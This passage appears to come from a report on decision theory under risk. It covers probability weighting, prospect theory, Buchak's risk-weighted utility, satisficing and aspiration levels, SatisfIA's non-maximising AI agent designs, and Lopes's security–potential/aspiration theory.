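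V = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The weighting function rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If w(p) = p², less likely gains lose a larger share of their weight, and the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, well below the stable job. If w(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88. So two people who agree on every utility and probability can still disagree about the start-up.

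An equivalent way to calculate V is to multiply each outcome's utility by a decision weight and add the results. An outcome's decision weight is w of the chance of doing at least that well minus w of the chance of doing better. If w squares probabilities, failure gets a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, though its probability is 0.20, and amazing success gets 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

The table applies the formula to the Allais lotteries, with w(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

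| Lottery | Expected utility | Value with squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities takes the riskier option both times. With squared weights, the agent takes the sure $1 million in the first choice but prefers the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do. Going from certainty to a 99% chance of at least $1 million reduces the weight on winning by 0.0199, while going from an 11% to a 10% chance of winning anything reduces it by only 0.0021.

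Squared weights also explain how an agent can refuse Rabin's small gamble and still take a large one. If utility equals money, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is worth −$100 + 0.25 × $210 = −$47.50, so the agent refuses it at any level of wealth. But the agent will risk $1,000 on a coin toss to win more than $3,000.

The formula weights decumulative probabilities because weighting each outcome's probability separately, as some psychologists did in the 1950s, leads to absurd choices. For example, a lottery with a 10% chance of $101 and a 10% chance of $100 dominates one with a 20% chance of $100. If the agent squares each probability separately, the better lottery is worth 0.01 × 101 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.01 and the worse one 0.04 × 100 = 4. Rank-dependent utility with the same squaring function gives 4.01 and 4, which ranks them correctly. The formula respects stochastic dominance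 whenever w is strictly increasing.

Wakker favours the theory but sees a main weakness in how its decision weights change. As an outcome improves, its weight stays the same until the outcome overtakes another, and then the weight changes suddenly. Suppose a coin toss pays $50 on heads and a different sum on tails, the weighting function squares probabilities, and utility equals money. Raising the tails prize from $49 to $50 adds 75 cents to the value of the toss, but raising it from $50 to $51 adds only 25 cents. Wakker calls such jumps ad hoc and thinks that a theory with them can only be an approximation.

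Squared weights cannot produce the pattern from the previous section, in which most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In both choices, the weight on the $4,000 is 0.64 times the weight on the $3,000, since 0.8² and (0.2/0.25)² are equal. Someone using squared weights who preferred the $3,000 in the first choice would therefore also prefer it in the second. Explaining the pattern requires a weighting function with a different shape.

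### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman estimated such a shape as part of cumulative prospect theory, which is meant to describe how people choose rather than how they should. The theory adds three things to rank-dependent utility. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of as levels of wealth. Second, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Third, one weighting function applies to the chance of gaining at least a given amount, and another to the chance of losing at least a given amount.

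The usual version has a value function v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses, where λ measures loss aversion. The weighting function for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the one for losses has the same form, with δ in place of γ. If γ is 1, w(p) = p. Below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between, so people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

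Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions comparing lotteries with series of sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ at 0.61, raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% adds 0.29 to its weight, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05. The students' median certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing was $36, so a typical student would have taken the sure $40 in this report's opening example.

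The table compares the students' median certainty equivalents for four other lotteries with the amounts that the median parameters imply. In each lottery, the alternative outcome is nothing.

| Lottery | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | From the median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
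| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

These people are risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk-averse about likely gains and unlikely losses. The full fourfold pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. Although a utility function that flattens in some places and steepens in others could produce this pattern at one scale of payoffs, Tversky and Wakker (1995) argue in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* that such a function cannot be the explanation, because the pattern holds over a wide range of payoffs.

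The evidence for a reference point comes from choices in which every amount shifts by the same sum. Suppose a coin toss loses $20 or wins $50. When Tversky and Kahneman made the loss $30 worse, students wanted the prize raised by $62 to compensate. Tversky and Kahneman also added $70 to both starting amounts, so that the toss paid $50 or $120 and nobody could lose. Students then wanted only $29 more on the higher payoff to make up for a $30 cut in the lower one. Rank-dependent utility has no reference point, so it gives no reason to expect such a large change from a $70 shift.

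The median parameters reproduce the choices between $3,000 and $4,000 but are less reliable elsewhere. For an even chance of losing $100 or winning a prize, they imply that people would need a prize of about $274 to accept the gamble, but the students asked for $202. In the Allais choice with the sure million, they give the gamble about 1.5 times the value of the sure sum, and so predict the wrong choice. This is mainly because the value function, x^0.88, barely flattens, which suits the experiment's amounts of up to $400 but not millions. The theory can still fit the Allais choices with a flatter value function, but the 1992 parameters are likely to produce similar errors when used to predict choices at very different stakes.

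Other studies support the shape of the curve more than the theory around it. Tversky and Wakker cite one in which only five of 114 participants had estimates inconsistent with a curve that is steep at both ends. They also cite a 1994 experiment that tested the axiom behind all rank-dependent theories, a version of independence restricted to changes that don't alter the ranking of outcomes. This axiom fared no better than ordinary independence. Cumulative prospect theory described the choices best, but its advantage was not statistically significant.

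The modeller is also free to choose the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so the reference point has to come from outside the formula. Changing it can turn gains into losses and reverse the predicted choice.

### Can weighting be rational?

Buchak instead uses the rank-dependent formula in a theory of how a rational agent may choose, called risk-weighted expected utility. She argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that choosing means to an end requires three judgements: how much each end matters, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Utilities express the first judgement and probabilities the second, but neither determines whether an agent should make sure of a decent outcome or try for an excellent one. Expected utility theory requires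 every agent to go by the average utility, whereas Buchak thinks agents may decide this for themselves, as they may decide what to value.

Her theory still rules out many preferences. The weighting function must respect dominance, and Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, which are weaker than those of expected utility theory, the agent chooses as if she had a single probability function, a single weighting function and a utility function unique up to scale and origin. The sequential arguments of the previous section apply to such an agent, and Buchak answers them at length in her book.

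One objection is that an agent who departs from expected utility acts against her own estimates. The man with squared weights expects a utility of 4.01 from the start-up and 4 from the stable job, yet he takes the stable job. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) gives this mismatch as a reason to be suspicious of any rival to expected utility. But the objection assumes that a lottery's value has to be an estimate of what it will yield. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, regards that reading as a convenience. A lottery's value can rank it against others without being a forecast, provided that the ranking respects dominance.

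Easwaran also extends the theory to agents with extreme priorities. Under the traditional maximin rule, an agent picks the lottery whose worst outcome is best and ignores everything else. It is therefore indifferent between a 50% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $100, since the worst outcome of both is nothing. Buchak's formula can reproduce maximin only with a weighting function that is zero for every probability below 1, and that function violates dominance.

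Easwaran's solution lets the weights go to infinity instead of stopping at 1. With w(p) = −log(1 − p), for example, the worst outcome has infinite weight and every other outcome has a finite, positive weight. The agent first compares the worst outcomes and, if they are equal, weighs the others. Suppose one lottery has equal chances of utility 2 or 0, and another has equal chances of 2, x or 0. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them when x is 1. An agent with the logarithmic weights is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and an agent with w(p) = tan(πp/2) is indifferent when x is about 0.73. These last two agents are both as cautious as possible about the worst outcome but differ in how cautious they are about the other outcomes.

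An agent that puts infinite weight on the worst outcome will give up any finite benefit to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of something slightly worse. A robot that gives absolute priority to obeying shutdown instructions has the same problem. If an agent puts infinite weight on both the worst and the best outcomes, it cannot compare a lottery that has the better maximum with one that has the better minimum.

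### A wider family

Rank-dependent utility is one of many theories that combine a utility function with a separate attitude to chance. *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2023) describes a family of them using the Lorenz curve, a tool for measuring inequality. For a country's incomes, the curve shows what share of the total goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. For a lottery, it shows how much of the expected utility comes from the worst outcomes. In the theory, a lottery's value is its expected utility multiplied by a discount factor that depends only on this curve. The factor is 1 for a sure thing, because it has no inequality.

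A natural discount is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. An even chance of $100 or nothing, with utility equal to money, has an expected utility of 50 and a Gini coefficient of 0.5, so its discounted value is 25. Squared weights also give 0.5² × 100 = 25, and the two methods agree for every lottery if the worst possible prize has a utility of zero. Averaging this discounted value with expected utility is the same as using w(p) = (p + p²)/2, which produces the pattern that squared weights alone could not. With utility equal to money, the sure $3,000 then beats the 80% chance of $4,000 by 3,000 to 2,880, and the 20% chance of $4,000 beats the 25% chance of $3,000 by 480 to about 469.

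Rank-dependent utility covers the cases where the discount is linear, meaning that the discount for a blend of two Lorenz curves is the same blend of their discounts. The family also includes disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes below the lottery's certainty equivalent, and agents that have several weighting functions and evaluate each lottery with the least favourable one.

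In every model in this family, adding the same amount to all utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which lottery the agent prefers. An analyst who knows the utility function can therefore work out the discount from choices over a narrow range of prizes and apply it to every other range. But the analyst must also know the utility function over the larger range, which cannot be learned from small gambles. In experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, two language models became more cautious as the stakes grew, which weighting alone cannot explain. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. With utility equal to money and a weight of 0.45 on the better outcome, such a gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.45 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.95 of its expected value, whether that is $10 or $10 million.

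### Misjudged odds or a concern for the worst?

The main objection to all these theories is that a decision weight looks like a mistaken probability. The man who gives failure a weight of 0.36, when he knows its probability is 0.20, seems to treat the start-up as riskier than it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell whether people weight probabilities or simply reason badly about them. If the weights are errors, a designer should correct them in an AI system rather than copy them from its user.

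Buchak replies that the weighting function measures how much an agent cares about the best possible outcomes, which is separate from how likely the agent thinks they are. Betting behaviour can reveal the difference. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if it lands tails. An agent whose utility equals money and who squares the probability of winning values each ticket at $25, because it gives extra weight to losing, whichever side of the coin that is. An agent that maximises expected money but wrongly believes heads has only a 25% chance values the heads ticket at $25 and the tails ticket at $75.

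The money managers' choices support the same conclusion. 53% of them made a combination of choices that is impossible for someone who maximises expected utility and keeps the same guesses about the odds of a rise in the Dow Jones in both problems. Nobody told the managers those odds, and some of their guesses were surely poor, but this result holds however poor the guesses were.

This reply does not rule out an error that depends on an outcome's rank, such as a habit of exaggerating the chance of the worst outcome. Choices alone cannot distinguish that habit from a real concern for the worst outcome. The suspicion of error is stronger for cumulative prospect theory than for Buchak's theory. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape of their curve by diminishing sensitivity, which means that a change in probability has less impact the further it is from impossibility or certainty. That sounds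 more like a fact about how people perceive numbers than a considered view of what matters.

The two explanations predict different responses to correction. An agent that misjudges the odds should change its choices when someone corrects it, whereas one that cares most about the worst outcome should accept the correction and choose as before. Some older OpenAI models moved towards risk neutrality when Mikaelson and colleagues gave them room to reason, which suggests that part of their apparent caution came from poor arithmetic. Anyone who fits a weighting function to an AI system's choices should therefore ask it for the probabilities and averages involved, and check whether its choices change once it has the right answers.

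## The case for choosing by a target

An agent that maximises expected utility, with or without weighted probabilities, picks the option with the highest score. On another view, the agent decides what would be good enough, called its target or aspiration level, and tries to reach it. Given a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100, an agent that needs $40 takes the sure sum, while one that needs $60 takes the gamble because $40 would fall short. The same agent can therefore look cautious or bold, depending on its target.

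### Satisficing and safety first

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices could do the calculations that economic theory required of them. He suggested that they simplify by giving every outcome one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price from $15,000 up as satisfactory. The seller then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops on finding one. This strategy, later called satisficing, can save a great deal of work. When Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions, looking sixteen moves ahead, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of roughly 10²⁴ legal ones.

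An obvious objection is that a seller should prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller needs a minimum acceptable price rather than a ranking of all prices. He added that using only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a good approximation if utility flattens sharply. Neither reply helps a seller who has both offers at the same time.

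Simon also acknowledged that several actions, or none, may guarantee a satisfactory outcome. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy had proposed a safety-first rule for investors who cannot rule out failure. Under this rule, they choose the portfolio with the lowest chance of a return below some disastrous level. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 8. If returns follow a bell curve and disaster means losing money, the chance of disaster is about 0.1% for the first portfolio and 11% for the second. If disaster means earning less than 5%, the chances are 31% and 27%, so an investor following the rule would choose the more volatile portfolio.

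### Risk as falling short

Under both rules, missing the target by a dollar is as bad as missing it by a million. In 1977 Peter Fishburn proposed a measure of risk that can take the size of the shortfall into account. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, describe it and test its predictions. For a lottery L and a target t, the risk is

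R(L) = the sum of pᵢ(t − xᵢ)^α over all outcomes xᵢ below t,

where α is zero or more and expresses how much the size of a shortfall matters. The table applies the measure to a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, with a target of $50.

| α | Risk of the sure $40 | Risk of the even chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,250 |

When α is zero, the risk is the chance of missing the target, and the sure $40 is the riskier option. When α is between 0 and 1, the agent cares mainly about whether it misses the target, and it is risk-seeking among outcomes below the target. When α is above 1, large shortfalls matter disproportionately, and the agent is risk-averse among those outcomes.

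In Fishburn's model, an agent prefers one lottery to another if the first has a mean at least as high and a risk at least as low, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. When α is 0, the gamble has the higher mean and the lower risk, so the agent prefers it. When α is 1, the gamble has the higher mean but also the higher risk, so the model does not rank the two options. Preferences based only on these comparisons are therefore incomplete.

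Many managers define risk relative to a target. Payne and colleagues cite a survey of the chief financial officers of Fortune 500 companies, about 35% of whom replied. Respondents most often defined a risky investment by its probability of not achieving a target rate of return. In other work they cite, a large majority of the managers studied had values of α below 1.

### A fixed target is a step in the utility function

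Choosing by a target sounds like an alternative to maximising expected utility, but in the simplest case the two are the same. Take a utility function s that is 1 for every outcome at or above the target and 0 for every outcome below it. The expected utility of a lottery is then

p₁s(x₁) + p₂s(x₂) + … + pₙs(xₙ).

Each term equals pᵢ if the outcome reaches the target and zero if it does not, so the sum is the probability of reaching the target. An agent that maximises this probability for a fixed target is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function has a single step.

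The same argument covers an agent that cares about both money and success. Suppose it adds ordinary expected utility to b times the chance of reaching the target. Grouping the terms by outcome gives

p₁[u(x₁) + b × s(x₁)] + … + pₙ[u(xₙ) + b × s(xₙ)],

which is expected utility again, with a function that jumps by b at the target. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, prove a result of this kind for a model that includes the overall probabilities of success and failure. Fishburn's measure fits the same mould if the agent subtracts a fixed multiple k of the risk from the mean. The utility function is then x from the target upwards and x − k(t − x)^α below it.

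An agent with a fixed target therefore satisfies the independence axiom, and no money pump can exploit it. It also cannot make the pair of choices that most people make in Allais's problems. With a target of $1 million, it prefers certain success to a 99% chance, and an 11% chance to a 10% chance. With a target of $5 million, it takes the riskier option both times. Adding ordinary utility does not change this, because the sum still satisfies independence. A target can account for the usual pattern only if the agent also weights probabilities or the target shifts with the options on offer.

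An agent with a pure step utility function and a target of $50 is also indifferent between $50 and $5,000, so it may pick a dominated lottery, though it never strictly prefers one. Adding even a little utility that rises with money removes this problem.

The jump can be detected in choices because it can give different gambles the same switching point. Suppose utility equals money, the target is $40 and reaching it adds 30 to utility. An even chance of $100 or nothing scores 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. Any sure sum below $40 scores less than 40, while a sure $40 scores 70, so if an experimenter raises the sure offer step by step, the agent switches from the gamble to the sure sum at exactly $40. It also switches at $40 if the chance of winning is 45% (a score of 58.5) or 35% (a score of 45.5). A smoothly rising utility function would give these three gambles different switching points.

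Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for such a jump at zero, where researchers often assume people have an aspiration level. Neither of their two experiments, which used simple and complex lotteries, supported one. This counts against a universal aspiration to avoid losing, but people could still have targets other than zero.

An AI system that chooses by a target can look cautious under one target and gamble under another. In the pension-fund scenario, Claude Opus 5 chose a sure 6% over an even chance of 12% or 2%. A target rule leads to the same choice if the fund's obligations require a return of 5% a year. If they require 8%, the rule leads to the gamble, because a 6% return would certainly fall short and the gamble has an even chance of meeting the target.

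### Uncertain targets and the aspiration equivalent

The equivalence also works in the other direction. A utility function that rises from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best has the same form as a cumulative probability, the chance that an uncertain quantity is at or below a given value. In *Utility–Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson cite work by Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi that treats the utility function as the distribution of an uncertain target that is independent of the lottery. Expected utility is then the chance that the lottery does at least as well as the target.

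For the square-root agent with payoffs from $0 to $100, the rescaled utility √x/10 gives a 50% chance that the target is $25 or less and a 63% chance that it is $40 or less. A sure $40 therefore meets the target with probability 0.63. An even chance of $100 or nothing meets it with probability 0.5, because $100 always reaches the target and $0 almost never does. The agent takes the sure sum, as it did when it was averaging utilities. An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent has a smooth utility function or an uncertain target.

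Abbas and Matheson prefer to keep beliefs separate from preferences, so they do not treat utility as a belief about a target. Instead they define the aspiration equivalent, a counterpart of the certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent is the sure sum that could replace a lottery without changing the expected utility. The aspiration equivalent is found by keeping the lottery and replacing the utility function with a single step, placed so that the expected utility stays the same. It is the amount at which the step occurs, so the chance that the lottery exceeds it equals the lottery's original expected utility.

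In one example, a lottery pays between $0 and $200, with payoffs most likely near $100 and steadily less likely towards either end. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.03, and the lottery's expected utility is about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty equivalent is about $77. The aspiration equivalent is about $44, the target that the lottery has a 90% chance of exceeding, which matches its expected utility. Greater risk aversion lowers both figures. A risk-neutral agent has an aspiration equivalent of $100 and a risk-seeking agent has a higher one, so a higher target corresponds to a greater appetite for risk. For a given lottery, one can convert a target into a coefficient of risk aversion and back. But the conversion changes with the lottery, so an agent with a fixed target and an agent with a fixed coefficient will eventually choose differently.

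Abbas and Matheson propose using aspiration equivalents to delegate decisions. A manager rewarded only for reaching $50 prefers a 51% chance of $50 to a sure $49, a choice few employers would want. If the employer instead sets each project's target at its aspiration equivalent, the manager's chance of reaching the target equals the employer's expected utility from the project. The manager then serves the employer by picking the project most likely to reach its target. However, to set these targets the employer must first work out every project's expected utility, and could then just name the best project. The main advantage is that many executives are more used to talking about targets than about utility.

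### Experiments that move the target

If people choose by a target, their choices should change when outcomes cross it. Payne and colleagues assumed that the target was zero and moved the outcomes by adding the same sum to every payoff or subtracting it. In their first experiment, 30 students chose from pairs of gambles with equal expected values. The table shows one pair, with the share of students who chose gamble A.

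| Shift | Gamble A | Gamble B | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% $44, 10% $0, 40% −$55 | 30% $10, 50% $0, 20% −$15 | 37% |
| Up $30 | 50% $74, 10% $30, 40% −$25 | 30% $40, 50% $30, 20% $15 | 17% |
| Down $30 | 50% $14, 10% −$30, 40% −$85 | 30% −$20, 50% −$30, 20% −$45 | 67% |

After the upward shift, B could not lose, and most students chose it. After the downward shift, B could not win, and most students chose A, even though it might lose $85. Over the eight pairs like this one, students switched in the predicted direction in 120 of 240 cases and in the opposite direction in 16. Students showed little sign of reversing in pairs where a shift moved both gambles or neither across zero. Ten students thought aloud as they chose, and most noticed early whether a gamble offered only gains or only losses.

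The second experiment used 42 students and showed the gambles as pie charts. In its two sets of gambles, 86% and 90% of the students chose the gamble whose outcomes were all above zero, but only 14% and 12% chose it when its outcomes were all below zero. In the third experiment, 84 managers at European firms considered the first experiment's gambles in units of $100,000. They chose the more spread-out gamble in each critical pair 35% of the time after an upward shift, when only that gamble could lose, and 66% of the time after a downward shift, when only that gamble could win.

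These results are hard to reconcile with a utility function that flattens at every level of wealth. An agent with such a function should choose the less spread-out gamble in each critical pair, whether the payoffs have shifted up or down. Only 24% of the 660 pairs of responses fitted that prediction. But the experiments do not distinguish a target from the reference point of cumulative prospect theory, since both lie at zero. For the pair in the table, cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 median parameters also predicts B after the upward shift and, by a small margin, A after the downward one.

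Setting the target directly while keeping the gambles the same isolates its effect better. In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, Lopes and Schneider asked 89 people for their preferences among six lotteries with many outcomes. The neutral condition offered no payment. In the low-aspiration condition, anyone who averaged at least $80 over three preferred lotteries received $2. In the high-aspiration condition, only the two people with the largest winnings received prizes, of $15 and $5. Slightly more than half of the participants became more risk-averse in the low-aspiration condition and more risk-seeking in the high-aspiration one, while the rest did not respond to the change in conditions.

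The participants who responded also behaved as an expected utility maximiser would. In the low condition, their real payment was a step function of their winnings. In the high condition, they had to beat an uncertain target set by other people's winnings. The participants who did not respond are harder to explain. They may have had attitudes to risk that a target did not affect, or they may not have thought a $2 prize worth the effort.

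A target can change people's choices with almost no effect on how risky they think the options are. In *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór*, Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012) asked 72 employees of a technology company to imagine investing a prize of 100,000 Polish złoty. Half needed a 10% return to pay for an attractive holiday, and half needed 20%. They rated the riskiness of three companies' shares from 0 to 7 and chose between pairs of them. The safest share's average rating was 1.44 with the lower target and 1.72 with the higher one, and the riskiest share's was 5.03 and 4.97. But 58% of the people with the lower target chose the safest share over the riskiest, compared with 33% of those with the higher target.

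Sokołowska and colleagues then asked 93 bridge players to imagine that they were halfway through a knockout match, either 35 points ahead or 35 behind. Each player chose between a safe contract and a risky one in six deals. In one deal, 95% of the players who were ahead chose the safe contract, compared with 69% of those who were behind. The players who were ahead chose the safe contract more often in all six deals, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In five of the deals, the two groups gave similar estimates of the chances of success.

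The ratings count against Fishburn's measure as an account of what people mean by risk. Raising the target from 10% to 20% cannot reduce a shortfall and will usually increase it, so people should have rated the same shares as riskier. They did not, although the managers in the earlier survey had defined risk as missing a target. Davies nevertheless builds a theory in *Rethinking Risk* on the intuition that risk is related to the probability of not achieving one's aspirations, and argues that it may explain effects that others attribute to loss aversion or utility curvature. That explanation could still hold for choices, because the target changed what people chose in the Polish experiments.

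Targets may not stay fixed for long. Hoffmann, Henry and Kalogeras (2013), in *Aspirations as reference points*, asked 172 people to state an aspiration and then make six risky choices in a row. The aspiration was the main influence on the early choices, but the participants' starting wealth became more important in the later ones. Choosing by a target is equivalent to having a step in the utility function only while the target stays fixed, so an analyst who fits one step to a whole sequence of such choices may estimate a target that guided none of them.

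### AI agents that meet an aspiration

Some researchers want to build AI agents that meet a target instead of maximising anything. They worry that if a designer specifies a goal slightly wrongly, an agent that maximises it may take extreme actions that nobody intended. SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops designs for such agents and calls their goals "aspirations".

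An aspiration in these designs limits the average over possible outcomes, not each individual outcome. The agent keeps a running total of some quantity, such as the number of apples it has bought, and must make the expected total equal a given value or fall within a given interval. An upper limit matters because an agent told only to achieve at least some amount could comply by maximising. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the idea to several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost.

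The agent has to carry its aspiration from one step to the next. In SatisfIA's basic algorithm, the agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it can reach from each situation. At each step, it considers two actions, one with an expected total at or below its aspiration and one with an expected total at or above it. It picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal its aspiration. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range it can still reach.

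Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and aspires to an expected total of one, the middle of its range from zero to two. Buying an apple on the first day would raise its expected total to 1.5, and not buying one would lower it to 0.5, so it tosses a coin. Either way, on the second day it aims for half an apple more, the middle of the remaining range, and tosses a coin again. It ends with no apples a quarter of the time, one apple half the time and two apples a quarter of the time. The average is one, although the agent misses that number half the time.

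SatisfIA proves that the algorithm always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step and relies on averages of averages adding up correctly.

Unlike the probability of reaching a fixed target, this goal is not a form of expected utility, because it violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent counts an option as acceptable only if its expected number of apples is one, and prefers acceptable options to unacceptable ones. It prefers one apple for certain to none. If each option is mixed at even odds with two apples for certain, the preference reverses, because the first mixture averages 1.5 apples and is unacceptable, while the second averages one and is acceptable.

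SatisfIA itself raises an objection based on the same feature. An agent might be asked to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by global mean temperature. It could meet this target by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The average temperature across the two outcomes would be right, but either outcome would be a disaster. Meeting a target therefore does not make an agent moderate, and the agent needs some other criterion for choosing among the many ways of meeting it.

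The designers regard this freedom as the main advantage of their approach. Usually only one plan, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximises a quantity, but a great many plans give it an acceptable average. The agent can therefore choose among them by safety criteria that do not depend on the task, such as how much each plan changes the environment. In the version by Dima and colleagues, the agent picks one candidate action by any criterion its designers like, and others that can bring the average back towards the aspiration. It then gives the first candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows.

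Finding good criteria is difficult. The SatisfIA project considers an agent that must gather 14 apples in a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under one criterion, the agent keeps its aspiration near the middle of its feasible range, and it harvests the maximum on the first two days. Under another, it avoids large harvests on any one day, so it waits four days and then has to harvest at the maximum rate. Adding the two criteria still produces a harvest of six on the first day. All three fail because the agent considers only the next step. The project proposes criteria that account for later steps, including the expected distance between the first and last states of the world and the amount of disorder the agent could cause if it tried.

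The designers also warn against making the agent minimise a combined measure of danger, because that measure could be as badly specified as the original goal. They recommend keeping some randomness in the choice and using safety criteria only to make some actions more likely than others. This reduces the pressure towards extremes, but choosing randomly among acceptable plans is safe only if few of them are dangerous. The proof covers the average total, not the plan's safety, so the safety criteria still need separate evidence.

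The designs also require engineers to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from what the system learns about the world. This excludes an agent that is a single trained neural network, so the proof does not apply to a language model that has only been told to aim for a target. Even with the intended architecture, an agent that does not maximise anything itself might cause other systems to maximise on its behalf, a problem outside the SatisfIA project's scope.

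## Lopes's theory of security, potential and aspiration

Lopes (1986), in *Between Hope and Fear*, argued that people both weight probabilities and choose by a target, and her account became SP/A theory. Weighting probabilities lets an agent care more about a lottery's worst outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify. Choosing by a target makes an agent cautious when a safe option is good enough and willing to take risks when it is not.

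### A theory of risk without risk

Lopes complained that 250 years of work had produced a theory of risk-taking "that fails to mention risk". In Bernoulli's account, a person takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 because the fourth thousand dollars feels smaller than the earlier ones, just as the difference between weights of 10 and 11 pounds feels smaller than the difference between 1 and 2. This explanation doesn't require the person to notice or fear any danger.

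Lopes made the same complaint about Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of probability weights. She compared the extra impact of reaching certainty to the abrupt switch listeners hear when a sound changes in equal steps from "ba" to "da". On both accounts, caution is a side effect of how people perceive quantities.

Personality psychologists explained risk-taking by what people want. In a game that David McClelland used in the 1950s, players threw rings onto a peg from any distance they liked. People with a strong drive to succeed tended to stand at a middling distance, where success was likely enough to be worth attempting but hard enough to be satisfying. People with a weak drive to succeed, especially if they feared failure, more often stood very close or very far away, where the result would be weak evidence of their ability. McClelland also considered whether ambitious children simply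 overrated their chances, and found that they did not when they could judge from past throws.

Lopes wanted explanations of this kind, but she found the experiments behind them too few and too unsystematic. So she kept the gambles and paired choices of experimental psychology but changed the theory.

Lopes's complaint is sound against theories that attribute caution to perception. It has less force against von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which, as she acknowledges, only summarise an agent's preferences. But people readily judge which of two gambles is riskier, and expected utility theory does not explain how they do it.

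Lopes also objected that perceptual theories describe an average person and ignore the minority who like to gamble. A modeller could give each person a separate utility function, but she thought such functions would only record preferences after the fact. This second objection is too strong, because a function fitted to some of a person's choices can still predict their other choices.

### Disposition and situation

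The first of Lopes's two factors is a lasting disposition. People who seek security look mainly at a lottery's worst outcomes, and people who seek potential look mainly at its best. She thinks that everyone has both motives, and that the weaker one matters mostly when the stronger one doesn't settle the choice. Security is much more often the stronger motive, which she attributes to parents who teach prudence and to hard experience. Like Buchak, she insists that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes expresses a goal and need not involve a mistake about their probability.

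The second factor is the aspiration level, which depends on the situation. Lopes gives three sources for it:

1. What it seems reasonable or safe to hope for. One participant turned down a lottery with a top prize of $130 because another offered a good chance of something near $100 and a possibility of much more.
2. The other options on offer. One woman chose a lottery that guaranteed at least $70, and gave that guarantee as her reason. When the alternative was a sure $100, she rejected the same lottery because it might pay less than $100.
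3. Outside demands. In a competitive board game that Lopes studied with Jeff Casey, players tended to choose riskier moves when they were in a bad position near the end of a round. A safe move might then leave them with no chance of winning.

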